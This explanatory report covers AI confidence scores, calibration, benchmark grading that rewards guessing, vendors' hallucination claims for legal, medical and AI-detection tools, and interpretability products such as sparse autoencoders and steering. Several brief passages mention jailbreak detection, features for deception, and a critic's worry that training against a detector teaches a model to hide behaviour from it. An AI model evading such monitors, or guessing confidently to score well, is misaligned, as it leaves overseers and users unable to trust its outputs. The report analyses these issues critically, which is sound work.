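The usual measure of whether confidence scores can be trusted is expected calibration error, or ECE. An evaluator sorts answers into groups by stated confidence, finds the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, giving larger groups more weight:

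ECE = Σ (nₘ / N) × | accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ |

where nₘ is the number of answers in group m and N is the total. Imagine a system that marks 100 answers 90% sure, of which 70 are right, and another 100 answers 60% sure, of which 55 are right. Then

ECE = ½ × |0.70 − 0.90| + ½ × |0.55 − 0.60| = 0.100 + 0.025 = 0.125

so the stated confidence is wrong by 12.5 percentage points on average. The measure doesn't distinguish a boastful system from a timid one.

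The system in the example is overconfident but still useful, because its 90% answers are right more often than its 60% answers. A company that keeps records could relabel 90% as 70% and 60% as 55%, and the scores would then match how often those 200 answers were right. It would have to do this again when its documents changed, since a score that is accurate for typed invoices may not be for handwritten ones.

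Without such records, nobody can tell what a score means. *Confidence percentages are theater* (2026), an opinion piece by the AI vendor Unless, argues that the number beside an AI answer usually measures nothing and is there because everyone expects it. The company has an interest in criticising other vendors' features, but a buyer can check the claim by asking a supplier what share of its "90%" answers proved correct, and on whose documents.

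### Token probabilities in developer tools

OpenAI's *Create chat completion*, the reference page for one of its developer interfaces, still listed logprobs, or log probabilities, in October 2026. The interface can return one for each token in the answer and for up to 20 alternatives at each position. The alternatives can be the most informative part. For example, if software that sorts customer emails gives "refund" a probability of 0.52 and "complaint" 0.47, a person should probably read the email.

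The page warns that support may differ for newer reasoning models. OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.2* says that GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 accept requests for logprobs only with reasoning effort set to "none". That is GPT-5.2's default, but developers who turn reasoning on get an error if they also request logprobs. The older GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 nano reject all requests for logprobs. Microsoft, which sells OpenAI's models through its cloud service, also listed logprobs as unsupported for reasoning models in 2025. In *Get logprobs at output token level*, a developer reports that Google's interface rejected requests for logprobs from Gemini 2.0 Flash.

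Developers had been using logprobs as confidence scores. In the forum thread *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?*, a developer who had moved from GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini to GPT-5 mini had to remove them and asked for an alternative. In *GPT-5.1/5.2*, another developer wanted a score for each label in a classification task, but the logprobs came back empty whenever they used Structured Outputs, which forces answers into a fixed format. The scores were missing even though tasks with a fixed list of labels are among the easiest places to check them.

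Some of these problems look like faults rather than policy. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a user got server errors when requesting two or more alternatives from GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, while GPT-5.1 returned up to five. Another user later got GPT-5.4 to work with 20, but GPT-5.4 mini still failed.

There are two plausible reasons for the general restriction, though OpenAI has given neither. First, the probabilities mean less after a model has reasoned. If the hidden chain of thought ends with "so the answer is B", the model will write B with near certainty even if the reasoning was wrong, and any doubt will have appeared earlier, in text the customer can't see. This is a better reason to show a warning than to return an error message. Second, the restriction may make the model harder to copy, because a rival can learn more from the probabilities of 20 alternatives than from the one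 word the model chose.

Speech recognition is an exception. Microsoft offered logprobs in 2025 for two of OpenAI's transcription models, to help developers "understand the model's confidence". An editor could use them to decide which words to listen to again.

### Google's double-check button

When Google launched its chatbot Bard, later renamed Gemini, in 2023, a "Google It" button sent the user's question to the search engine. Platformer's *How Google taught AI to doubt itself* describes the change later that year to a button that checked the answer itself. According to Google's *Double-check responses from Gemini Apps*, it searched the web for content related to each statement and then coloured the text:

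- Green meant that Google had found content likely to be similar.
- Orange meant that it had found content likely to be different, or nothing relevant.
- No colour meant that there was too little information, or that the statement wasn't meant to be factual.

An orange highlight could therefore mark a false statement or a true one that nobody had written about online. A green highlight could mark a myth that many websites repeat, and the link beside it didn't necessarily lead to a page that Gemini had used to produce its answer.

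Google made stronger claims for the button in its announcement than on its help page. In the announcement, quoted in Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Gemini Adds Related Content & Verification Links*, the company said the feature "verifies responses" and shows which statements the web corroborates or contradicts. On the help page, it promised only "likely similar" and "likely different" content.

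Still, the button compared the answer with evidence from outside the model, which a model's own confidence score can't do. It also drew attention to particular statements instead of casting doubt on the whole answer. Microsoft's *Make clear how well the system can do what it can do*, part of a design toolkit, uses the button as an example of how to express uncertainty visually.

Google still listed double-checking in an index of Gemini help pages in May 2026. By October, the page had become Google's *View related sources from Gemini Apps*, which covers links to sources but not the coloured highlights. This suggests that Google withdrew the button between those dates, although help pages don't always change at the same time as products. Google's *Release Notes* (2026) for the Gemini app don't announce the removal in any entry from September 2025 to July 2026. Readers can still use the links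 to check a statement, but they no longer have highlights to show which statements may need checking.

As of late 2026, ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Copilot do not appear to show a measured probability beside ordinary answers. Users mostly have to judge how uncertain an answer is from its wording, or ask the chatbot. TechRadar's *What are you unsure about?* recommends asking ChatGPT that question as a follow-up.

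Developers using OpenAI's models can also ask for more cautious wording. OpenAI's guide to GPT-5.2 includes a sample instruction for legal, financial and other sensitive subjects that has the model check its answer for "overly strong language" and soften it. This could prevent some unjustified certainty. But the choice of what to soften is left to the model, and the instruction provides no way to tell whether the softened statements are more likely to be wrong than the rest.

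### How training for users affects calibration

Kalai and colleagues explain why pretraining, the stage in which a model first learns to predict text, tends to make its probabilities trustworthy. Training penalises the model by −log p, where p is the probability it gave to the text that came next. If the model consistently gives its favoured responses too much probability, lowering those probabilities will reduce the average penalty, so training should correct the excess. Their proof concerns a weaker form of calibration than ECE measures, but training pushes the model towards the stronger form too.

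Companies then turn the model into an assistant through further training, called post-training. In 2023, OpenAI compared GPT-4 before and after this stage, in plots that Kalai and colleagues reprint. On multiple-choice questions, the pretrained model was well calibrated, meaning the probabilities it gave to A, B, C and D closely matched how often each was correct. They matched less closely after reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good answers.

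That comparison covers one old model and one type of question. Outsiders would struggle to repeat it on today's leading models, because companies usually sell only the post-trained version and often withhold the probabilities. They can still compare a chatbot's stated confidence with how often it is right. The British fact-checking organisation Full Fact has begun a series of reports on AI chatbots. The first, *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, says in the rest of its title that they have "a confidence problem". This warning is more recent than the GPT-4 plots, but it doesn't isolate the effect of post-training.

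The harm probably depends on what the training rewards. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, argue that a reward based only on whether an answer is correct gives a model no reason to avoid guessing, and often makes its calibration worse. They had models state a percentage after reasoning, and added a Brier score to the reward. This penalises the squared difference between confidence and result:

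penalty = (stated confidence − result)²

where the result is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. A model that is right 70% of the time will lose 0.30 on average if it always claims 100%, 0.25 if it claims 50%, and 0.21 if it claims 70%. The accurate claim costs least. The reward for correctness has to stay, since a model could otherwise avoid any penalty by giving an absurd answer and claiming 0% confidence.

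Damani and colleagues found that this improved both calibration and accuracy. Post-training therefore doesn't have to make a model overconfident, but a product team has to decide that calibration is worth training for.

### Why tests reward guessing

Kalai and colleagues think models keep guessing partly because of how the field grades them. A correct answer earns one point, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn nothing, so even a guess with a 5% chance of being right has a higher expected score than "I don't know".

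Suppose two models each know the answers to 60 of 100 questions. The first declines to answer the remaining 40, while the second guesses and gets 10 of them right.

| | Careful model | Guessing model |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 60 | 70 |
| Wrong | 0 | 30 |
| "I don't know" | 40 | 0 |
| Score with no penalty | 60 | 70 |
| Score with a penalty of 3 per wrong answer | 60 | −20 |

If a developer publishes the first score, the model will appear to have improved even though it gives 30 more false answers. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of ten popular benchmarks they examined, which included tests of science, mathematics and programming, gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, could give partial credit, but under its rubric "I don't know" might still score lower than a fair answer containing a falsehood.

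Their remedy is to state a penalty in the instructions for each question. Let c be the model's chance of being right. With one point for a correct answer, a penalty of 3 for a wrong one and nothing for declining, the expected score from answering is

c − 3(1 − c) = 4c − 3

which is above zero only if c is more than 75%. In general, a penalty of t/(1 − t) makes answering worthwhile only above confidence t, so a threshold of 50% needs a penalty of 1 and a threshold of 90% needs a penalty of 9. (The paper gives 2 as the penalty for 75%, but its own formula gives 3.)

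Stating the confidence threshold matters because the right level of caution depends on the task. A wrong film suggestion does little harm, but a wrong dose of medicine can kill. If the instructions give the threshold, one model can do well at every level by answering more or fewer questions. An evaluator can also check whether the model adjusts properly without asking it for a percentage.

The argument about incentives is sound, but Kalai and colleagues don't show how much of the overconfidence in commercial models comes from these tests. They ran no experiment in which changing the grading made a model more honest. Three of the four worked at OpenAI, which could reward honesty in its own training without waiting for other benchmarks to change. But its models might then look worse on the leaderboards, as the careful model does in the table. Human ratings can also encourage overconfidence,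 since raters often prefer confident answers, according to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025).

Customers also sometimes want a model to guess. A programmer can run doubtful code and discard it if it fails, so a model that declined every difficult task would be less useful to her. Someone asking a factual question often can't test the answer this way. Web search helps, but as Kalai and colleagues point out, the old grading still rewards a guess when the search finds nothing.

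### What people do with signs of uncertainty

People treat the absence of a warning as a sign of confidence. In an experiment in *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), participants saw an AI assistant's answers and chose whether to rely on them or look up the answer. Nearly 90% relied on answers with confident wording, and about 90% looked up the answer when the wording was doubtful. But nearly 90% also relied on plain statements such as "The answer is (A)". A company that removes hedges to make answers easier to read therefore also makes them seem more certain.

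People can also learn how much to trust an assistant's expressions of confidence, if those expressions are reliable. After about 20 rounds with a well-calibrated Marvin, participants relied on confident answers 99% of the time and on doubtful ones about 1% of the time. With an underconfident Marvin, they scored 66% at first and 98% in later rounds, when its wording had become accurate. The experiment gave people quick and repeated feedback, which someone who asks a chatbot about a pension once a year won't get.

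Hedging can discourage people from accepting good answers as well as bad ones. In 2024, Kim and colleagues compared confident answers with ones that included phrases such as "I'm not sure". The hedged answers made people less confident in the system and less willing to accept what it said. Accounts of the effect on accuracy conflict. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) reports that the study found no improvement, but the original paper's abstract reports that participants' accuracy rose.

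Showing uncertainty can raise or lower a person's accuracy, depending on which answers it leads her to reject. Suppose an assistant is right on 80 of 100 questions, and a person gets half right when she ignores it. If she accepts every answer, she scores 80. If vague hedging makes her reject 30 answers at random, she scores 71. If a good signal makes her reject all 20 wrong answers and only 10 right ones, she scores 85. She rejects 30 answers in both of the last two cases, but her score rises only when the signal helps her pick out the wrong ones. Rejecting answers at random would help her only if the assistant were wrong more than half the time.

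More information doesn't necessarily produce this kind of selective doubt. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* cites work by Schemmer and colleagues in which explanations made people more likely to accept correct advice but no better at rejecting incorrect advice. It also cites Rechkemmer and Yin, who found that a system's stated confidence affected what people believed about its answers, but its observed accuracy had a stronger effect on whether people accepted those answers.

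The label on a score can also be ambiguous. One reader might take "90% confident" to mean that nine in ten such answers are true, while another might think it means that 90% of this answer is true. A misread or badly calibrated score can do the most damage when people can't check the answer, because they have little else to judge it by.

### Signals that aren't hedges

Companies have an understandable commercial objection to showing uncertainty. Customers dislike an assistant that qualifies every sentence, and a competitor's product will seem more capable if it simply answers. Blanket warnings are also uninformative, because a reminder that AI can make mistakes can't help anyone tell a good answer from a bad one if it appears after every answer.

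But a tool can give a useful signal without weakening the prose. *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough* (2023) tested AI-written code with 30 programmers, comparing plain code with two kinds of highlighting. One marked the tokens the model had been least likely to generate, and the other marked the tokens a separate model predicted a programmer would edit. Highlighting the predicted edits helped people finish faster and make more targeted changes. Highlighting the low-probability tokens didn't provide the same help.

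The difference makes sense, because a model may give a low probability to an unusual but correct variable name and a high one to a common mistake. Programmers want to know where checking the code will help. The participants also asked for explanations of the highlights and for control over how uncertain a token had to be before the tool marked it. The study was small and concerned code, which programmers can edit and test, so the result may not apply to tax or health advice.

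The same approach suits many business products. An invoice system can send figures below a chosen level of confidence to a clerk and process the rest without comment. If checking a figure costs £1 and an error costs £20, the clerk should check any figure with more than a 5% chance of being wrong, assuming she always catches the error. This calculation works only if the scores are well calibrated, but customers never have to read a statement of uncertainty.

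## Who checks the accuracy figures that vendors publish for these features?

Outsiders seldom check the accuracy figures that vendors publish. When they tested legal research tools and a detector of AI-written text, they measured far lower accuracy than the vendors claimed. A company with good records can compare a product's confidence scores with its own results, but a buyer who has not used the product yet has to start from the vendor's figure. The vendor chose the test questions, defined what counted as an error and decided whether to publish the result.

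### "Hallucination-free" legal citations

Courts punish lawyers who cite cases that don't exist, so lawyers want a research tool that never invents one. LexisNexis, one of the two companies that dominate American legal research, advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations" for its assistant Lexis+ AI. An executive at the other, Thomson Reuters, which owns the legal database Westlaw, said that retrieving the relevant law before writing an answer reduced hallucinations "to nearly zero".

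*Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2024) tested these claims with 202 questions. Eighty covered general legal research, 70 concerned differences between courts or changes in the law, 30 asked for simple facts such as who wrote an opinion, and 22 contained a false premise. The researchers registered the questions in advance, so they couldn't select the ones that produced mistakes. They entered the questions and graded the answers by hand. Another grader, using only the written criteria, re-graded 48 answers and agreed with the original grade on 85.4% of them.

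They counted an answer as hallucinated if it contained a false statement or cited a source that didn't support it. They called an answer incomplete if the tool declined to answer or gave no source for its main claims. The last column below excludes incomplete answers.

| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, as a share of complete answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
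| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI (Thomson Reuters) | 20% | 62% | 17% | 46% |

Ask Practical Law AI matched Lexis+ AI's hallucination rate only because it left so many questions unanswered. Westlaw's tool had more chances to make a mistake because it wrote the longest answers, averaging 350 words compared with 219 for Lexis+ AI. All three tools hallucinated less often than GPT-4 did without access to a legal database.

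Many of the errors involved real cases. When asked for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional, Lexis+ AI described a real case and gave its citation. The citation was "hallucination-free" only in the sense that the case exists. Westlaw's tool reported that the Nebraska Supreme Court had reversed the US Supreme Court on a matter of federal law, which a state court has no power to do.

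Westlaw's tool also sometimes stated rules from overruled cases without citing those cases. Magesh and colleagues suspect that the software hides citations to cases marked as bad law but keeps the sentences based on them. If so, a feature meant to protect lawyers from bad citations makes the least reliable claims harder to check.

### The dispute over the Stanford study

The first version of the study, published in May 2024, did not cover Westlaw's main research tool because Thomson Reuters had turned down three requests for access. The researchers instead tested Ask Practical Law AI, which draws only on the company's guides, checklists and similar material. Critics called the comparison unfair, according to LawSites' *Stanford Will Augment Its Study Finding that AI Legal Research Tools Hallucinate* (2024). One of them asked Westlaw's tool why Justice Ginsburg had dissented in the Supreme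 Court's same-sex marriage case, a question that Ask Practical Law AI had got wrong. Westlaw's tool correctly replied that she hadn't dissented.

In Thomson Reuters' *AI on Trial*, a senior product manager wrote that the company had designed Ask Practical Law AI to decline questions outside its source material. She was confident that the results of a follow-up study of the Westlaw tool would be positive. The company then provided access to the Westlaw tool, which answered about twice as many questions accurately as Ask Practical Law AI but also hallucinated nearly twice as often.

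LexisNexis told LawSites that its own analysis had found a much lower hallucination rate, and that it had since released an upgrade that addressed many of the problems. It also explained that "linked" meant a user could follow a hyperlink to the source. The company still used the study in its marketing. Its *Stanford Study Finds Lexis+ AI Provides Accurate Responses* promotes the finding that Lexis+ AI gave accurate answers more than three times as often as Ask Practical Law AI.

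Thomson Reuters told Artificial Lawyer, a legal technology news site, that its own tests showed about 90% accuracy. It had used hundreds of questions typical of its customers. Two lawyers graded each answer, and a more senior lawyer settled disagreements.

The two sides measured different things, which probably explains much of the gap between 42% and 90%. Magesh and colleagues chose difficult questions and don't present their rates as estimates of how often lawyers encounter errors in everyday work. A quarter of the Westlaw tool's answers were incomplete, which counted against its accuracy. Thomson Reuters used "hallucination" to mean only fabrication, and argued that inaccuracies often appear beside the right answer, where a lawyer who checks the sources can catch them. A lawyer might reasonably prefer a test based on typical questions, but Thomson Reuters hasn't published its test data,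 so she can't check the questions or the grades.

### Later tests of legal tools

The evaluation company Vals AI reported much better results in October 2025. In its *VLAIR* (2025), three smaller legal products answered 78% to 81% of 200 research questions accurately, and ChatGPT scored 80%. Lawyers working without generative AI scored 71%, according to Vals AI's *Alexi* (2025). Lawyers and law librarians graded the answers without knowing which product each one came from. The legal products cited better sources than ChatGPT but were no more accurate on average.

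Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI's benchmarking report for legal research is out* pointed out that the market leaders were missing from the report. Vals AI tests a product only with the vendor's consent and lets vendors withdraw before publication. At least one major vendor took part and then kept its results private, according to Practice Source's *Vals Legal AI Research Report Published*. Some of the companies Vals AI tested are also its customers. Even if the grading is fair, letting vendors withdraw can distort the results. If the worst three of ten vendors drop out, the published average will be higher than the average for all ten.

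*Benchmarking Legal RAG* (Afane, Hariri and colleagues, 2026) tested the market leaders, Westlaw and LexisNexis, which both advertise tools that compare the laws of all 50 states. The researchers asked the tools 1,647 yes-or-no questions about unemployment insurance and checked the responses against a survey that lawyers at the US Department of Labor spend six months compiling. Westlaw's tool was right 58% of the time and Lexis+ AI 64%. Answering "yes" to every question would have scored about 50%.

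Westlaw's tool reported 596 laws that weren't in the government's survey. Lexis+ AI had the opposite problem, finding only 29% of the laws in the survey. Half of its answers also changed when the researchers asked 24 of the questions about three states at a time instead of all 50.

Some of the researchers behind these results had helped build a rival tool, STARA, which scored 83%. Westlaw's tool accepted only 300 characters, so they had to cut most of the background that normally accompanies each question. The government's survey was also incomplete. In 135 of the 181 cases where STARA seemed to have reported a law that didn't exist, the law was real and the government lawyers had missed it.

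Correcting these cases raised STARA's score to 92%, but the researchers did not fully re-check the commercial tools. This probably matters little for Lexis+ AI, because its accuracy would rise only to about 70% even if all 97 of the extra laws it reported were real.

Nobody has published a repeat of the 2024 questions on the current products, so it isn't clear how much they have improved.

### A hallucination rate of 1 in 100,000

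Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sells software that drafts summaries of hospital patients' records. According to the law firm Troutman Pepper (2024), it advertised a "critical hallucination rate" of less than 0.001% and a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 in 100,000, which is also 0.001%.

The figure means little without a definition of "severe". Suppose reviewers find 2,000 errors in 100,000 summaries, but none meets the company's definition. The company could report a severe hallucination rate of zero, and a hospital might conclude that the summaries were almost perfect. The hospital would also need to know whether the rate was per summary or per sentence.

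Such a low rate is also hard to prove. If the true rate of severe errors is p per summary, the chance of finding none in n summaries is (1 − p)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that p is below 1 in 100,000, reviewers would need

(1 − 0.00001)ⁿ = 0.05, so n ≈ 300,000

They would therefore have to check about 300,000 summaries without finding a single severe error. At five minutes per summary, this would take 25,000 hours. Pieces had enough summaries for this check, having generated more than 5.4 million, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising*.

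In September 2024 the Texas attorney general alleged that the accuracy figures Pieces published were probably inaccurate and might have broken the state's law on deceptive trade practices. Pieces denied breaking the law but agreed to a settlement. Under the settlement, it must tell customers what its metrics mean or have an outside auditor substantiate them, according to Kelley Drye's *The Eyes of Texas are on AI*. It must also disclose known risks of error and how it calculates its metrics, according to State AG Report.

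Pieces objected that the settlement concerned only its reporting of hallucination rates and did not question the safety of its products. In a statement quoted by Alder in *The HIPAA Journal*, the company said it had used its own severity-based classification and that the industry had no standard one. The lack of a standard is a fair point, but it makes a published definition more important. The settlement should help hospitals interpret the company's figures, although Texas did not supply a measured rate to replace the one it disputed.

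### A 98% claim and a 53% result

Workado sold a tool that estimated whether a person or an AI had written a text, and advertised it as 98% accurate. In April 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission alleged that independent testing had found it was 53% accurate on general-purpose content.

The training data probably explains much of the difference. Workado said on its website that the model was trained on blogs, Wikipedia and essays, but according to the complaint, as quoted in Truth in Advertising's *2025 Deceptive Ad Trends* (2025), it was trained on abstracts of scholarly articles. Workado had not built or fine-tuned the model, or tested it on the marketing copy and other plain writing that its customers usually submitted. A detector that works well on abstracts could fail on blogs, so a single accuracy figure can mislead even if it comes from a real test.

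Truth in Advertising describes the 53% as the share of AI-written texts that the tool recognised. If this is correct, the figure doesn't measure how often the tool mistook human writing for AI, which matters more to someone accused of cheating.

In August 2025, the FTC approved a final order that bars Workado from advertising the tool's accuracy without "competent and reliable evidence". The law firm Crowell & Moring notes in *FTC Cracks Down on AI Model’s AI Detection Claims* (2025) that the standard for such evidence is still developing.

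### How hallucination detectors work

Some companies, including Vectara, Microsoft and AWS, sell software that looks for errors in other models' answers. The most common method uses a model to score how well the source supports an answer, and the customer's software can block or flag anything below a chosen score. AWS calls its version contextual grounding checks. Such a check should catch an answer that gives a three-year warranty when the manual gives two years, but it will pass a wrong answer that matches an out-of-date manual.

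AWS also sells Automated Reasoning checks, which compare answers with formal rules. Suppose a shop gives refunds only within 30 days and with a receipt. An expert could write this as

refund → (days ≤ 30) and receipt

If the assistant promises a refund after 40 days, the software turns the promise into "refund = true, days = 40" and finds that it contradicts the rule. According to AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?*, the customer also learns why the answer failed.

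AWS has changed its claims for this feature. *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails now supports Automated Reasoning checks (Preview)* (2024) said that such tools were "not guessing or predicting accuracy". Eight months later, *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025) claimed "up to 99% accuracy at detecting correct responses". The logic is exact, but the software can make mistakes when it translates ordinary language into that logic. For example, a customer who bought something "about a month ago" may or may not be within a 30-day limit. HKU SPACE AI Hub's *Build verifiable explainability into financial services workflows with Automated Reasoning checks* (2025) acknowledges that the method needs precise rules and can't handle ambiguous situations.

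The 99% figure is also a best case, as "up to" indicates, and it describes detecting correct responses rather than catching incorrect ones. Software that approved every answer would detect 100% of the correct ones. A buyer needs to know how many wrong answers the tool catches and how many right answers it flags by mistake, on documents and rules like her own.

Even then, the usefulness of an alarm depends on how common errors are. Suppose a detector flags 95% of false statements and wrongly flags 5% of true ones. If b is the share of statements that are false, then

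P(false | flagged) = 0.95b / [0.95b + 0.05(1 − b)]

The table shows the result for 10,000 statements.

| | 1% are false | 20% are false |
|---|---|---|
| False statements | 100 | 2,000 |
| False statements flagged | 95 | 1,900 |
| True statements flagged | 495 | 400 |
| Share of alarms that are mistaken | 84% | 17% |

The detector is 95% accurate whether errors are common or rare, but when only 1% of answers contain errors, about five in six of its alarms are false. If a company switches to a model that writes more accurate answers, a larger share of the alarms will therefore be false, even though the detector hasn't changed. At the 1% error rate, software that never raised an alarm would be 99% accurate.

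A detector can still save work when most of its flags are false alarms. Someone who checks the 590 flagged statements will see 95 of the 100 errors without reading the other 9,410 statements. But if the company blocks flagged statements automatically, it will remove 495 true ones. AI-text detectors have the same problem. If Workado's tool had really been 98% accurate on both human and AI writing, a teacher with 1,000 essays, ten of them by AI, would have caught about ten cheats and wrongly suspected about 20 other students.

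### Why some claims changed and others didn't

Workado had to withdraw its claim because outsiders could test the tool, the measure was simple and a regulator could act on the result. A text's author is either a person or an AI, so the company could not explain away a score of 53% by defining errors differently. Texas got Pieces to accept new disclosure rules even though the state published no test of the product, which suggests that legal pressure can at least make a vendor define what it measures.

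Access to the legal tools exposed errors that the marketing had not mentioned, but it didn't settle the argument because each side could keep its own definition of hallucination. The vendors also faced less legal pressure than their customers. In *United States v. Farris* (April 2026), the Sixth Circuit, a US appeals court, considered briefs that a lawyer had prepared with CoCounsel, an AI assistant from Thomson Reuters. The briefs cited real cases, but the court could not find the quoted passages in those cases. It removed the lawyer from the case and denied him payment for the appeal, according to the State Bar of Michigan's *e-Journal Summary* (2026).

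Court rules also tend to make users responsible. In 2026, New York adopted a model rule, which judges may choose to apply, requiring people who use AI in court filings to understand each tool's "capabilities and limitations". Williams (2026) argues in *From Process to Evidence* that nobody has collected the evidence they would need to do this. The state bar association acknowledges that independent benchmarks aren't available, yet its guidance tells legal aid organisations to track their own error rates. Checking each answer only partly makes up for the missing evidence, because a lawyer can look up every case that a tool cites but would have to redo the research to find an important case that it missed.

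Williams, who works for the New York courts, wants computer scientists to build shared tests and software that law firms can run on their own documents and rerun when the tools or the law change. Such testing would be difficult without the vendors' cooperation. When Magesh and colleagues ran their study, LexisNexis's terms of service prohibited automated queries.

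## What happened when tools for inspecting models and training data were offered to customers?

Some companies sell tools that read a model's internal numbers or search the data it learned from. The best-documented commercial uses are detecting information such as personal data in a message and changing how a model behaves. Explanation has been harder to sell on its own. The first hosted service for browsing and editing a model's concepts closed after about 14 months, and the company behind it now sells research software and help from its researchers.

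### How the tools find concepts and change them

As a language model reads a text, each of its layers turns every token into a long list of numbers called activations. A probe is a small classifier that looks for a concept in those numbers. To build a simple probe for cheating, a researcher collects examples with and without cheating, averages the activations in each group and subtracts one average from the other:

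d = mean(h | cheating) − mean(h | no cheating)

where h is the list of activations. The probe then scores new text by how far its activations point in the direction d. The researcher has to know in advance what she is looking for, and needs labelled examples of it.

A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, looks for concepts without labels. It is a second network that learns to rewrite the activations as a combination of a few "features" from a long list, and then to rebuild the original numbers from those features:

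z = TopK(W_enc h), h ≈ W_dec z

TopK keeps only the largest values and sets the rest to zero, so only a handful of features represent each token. Someone then reads the texts that activate a feature most strongly and names the feature. The name is a guess, and a feature labelled "refunds" might respond to any complaint that mentions money.

Steering uses the same directions to change the model's output. As the model generates text, software either adds a multiple of a feature's direction to the activations (h′ = h + αd) or holds the feature at a fixed value. The model then continues from the altered activations.

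These uses differ in how easy they are to check. A probe for phone numbers can be tested on messages where people have already marked them. Steering can be tested by looking at whether the model's behaviour changes as intended, and what else changes. An explanation such as "the model refused because its 'danger' feature was active" needs further experiments, because the feature may have the wrong name or play no part in the refusal.

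### From Golden Gate Claude to Ember

In May 2024, Anthropic applied SAEs to Claude 3 Sonnet, a model it was selling at the time. The AI software company Klu (2026) describes three SAEs with 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. Some features seemed to represent deception or security flaws in code, and another represented the Golden Gate Bridge. Anthropic fixed the bridge feature at a high value to create Golden Gate Claude, which suggested driving across the bridge and paying the toll when asked how to spend $10. Anthropic let the public talk to this version for about a day.

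This free demonstration of control showed that the feature affected what Claude wrote, which a list of matching texts could not have shown. It also showed a weakness of steering, because the bridge turned up in answers where nobody wanted it. Anthropic didn't compare steering with the obvious alternative of telling Claude to keep mentioning the bridge. AxBench, a benchmark published in 2025, made a similar comparison on two of Google's small Gemma models and found that a written instruction worked better than any steering method it tested.

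Goodfire, an interpretability company in San Francisco, turned the technique into a service called Ember in December 2024, which it described as the first hosted interface of its kind. Developers could look up features in two of Meta's Llama models, see which were active in their own data, and strengthen or weaken them. A mode called Auto Steer chose which features to adjust and by how much, based on a short description of the behaviour the developer wanted.

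Goodfire's examples at launch were mostly about control and detection. In one, software detected signs of a jailbreak (a prompt designed to get around a model's safety rules) and turned up the model's "refusal" feature in response. Goodfire wrote that this made the model much more resistant to jailbreaks without affecting its performance, speed or cost. In another, a decision tree sorted financial texts by sentiment using only three features, including "gradual improvement" and "business expansion", and was right 75% of the time.

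Anyone can follow a decision tree with three inputs, which is an advantage over most classifiers. But the announcement gives no score for a simpler method on the same texts, such as always giving the most common answer. Goodfire wrote only that early tests suggested possible advantages in speed and cost over prompting and fine-tuning (further training for a particular task).

At a conference in 2025, Goodfire's Mark Bissell used Ember to find and fix a case in which a Llama model failed to keep something confidential. According to AI Engineer, which ran the conference, the demonstration showed that a developer could inspect and fix one failure, but guarantees like those of ordinary software were still a goal. AI Engineer also reports that Goodfire deprecated both the demonstration and Ember's programming interface in February 2026.

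### What Goodfire sells now

Goodfire retired Ember's interface in the same month that it announced raising $150 million at a valuation of $1.25 billion. Its paper *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI* describes a "model design environment" for studying models, changing their behaviour and monitoring them in use. Goodfire's researchers use it with selected customers, mostly ones with high-stakes or very advanced models.

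Later in 2026, Goodfire released some of its internal software as Silico, an AI agent that plans and runs experiments on models. According to the podcast page for The Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico*, Silico costs businesses $1,000 a month per user, while projects staffed by Goodfire's researchers can easily cost more than $1 million.

The new products suggest why Ember was hard to sell, although Goodfire's public account of the change gives no reason. A developer with a list of active features still has to decide which ones matter, test whether they cause the problem and find a fix that doesn't break something else. Most companies have nobody to do that work. They can also get much of what steering offers by rewriting a prompt, which costs almost nothing.

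Control remains a large part of the business. Goodfire says it used interpretability during training to halve one model's hallucinations. In *goodfire and training on interpretability*, a critic on the forum LessWrong worried that training a model against a detector eventually makes the detector worse, because the model learns to do the same thing in a form the detector misses. The critic wasn't sure whether this applied to Goodfire, whose method is meant to select which parts of each training update to apply instead of just penalising whatever the detector flags.

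Goodfire's clearest example of explanation comes from medicine. Prima Mente, one of its first customers (SiliconANGLE, 2026), built a model that analyses epigenetic data, the chemical markings that affect how genes work. Goodfire studied the model and reported a new class of biomarkers for Alzheimer's disease. The customer wants to learn about the disease, so the explanation can be tested outside the model. If the biomarkers also distinguish patients from healthy people in new blood samples, they are useful even if Goodfire has misunderstood parts of the model.

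### How Rakuten used probes to find personal data

The Japanese technology company Rakuten, one of Ember's first users, needed to remove names, addresses, phone numbers and email addresses from messages before its AI agents processed them further. Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* (2025) describes the result as the first known business use of SAEs to screen a language model's data.

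The system passes each message to Llama 3.1 8B, a smaller model than the one that answers the customer, and reads its activations about a third of the way through its layers. An SAE converts 4,096 activations for each token into 32,768 possible features, only a few of which are active. A classifier then uses those features to detect whether the token belongs to a name, an address or another kind of personal data. The system doesn't inspect the larger model, so Rakuten was buying a detector and learned nothing from it about why its agents gave a particular answer.

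Because this was detection, Goodfire could measure how well it worked. Recall is the share of real personal data that a tool finds, and precision is the share of its alarms that are correct. Their combined score is

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Rakuten cared most about recall, because a missed address could end up in another system, while a false alarm would only hide a harmless word. Goodfire compared its probe with several alternatives.

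| Alternative | How the SAE probe compared |
|---|---|
| Asking the same Llama model in a prompt | F1 of 96%, against 51% for the prompt |
| Asking GPT-5 mini | Similar performance at about a tenth of the cost |
| Asking Claude Opus 4.1 | Similar performance at about 1/500 of the cost |
| Probes that read the raw activations | Higher recall on Rakuten's real messages |
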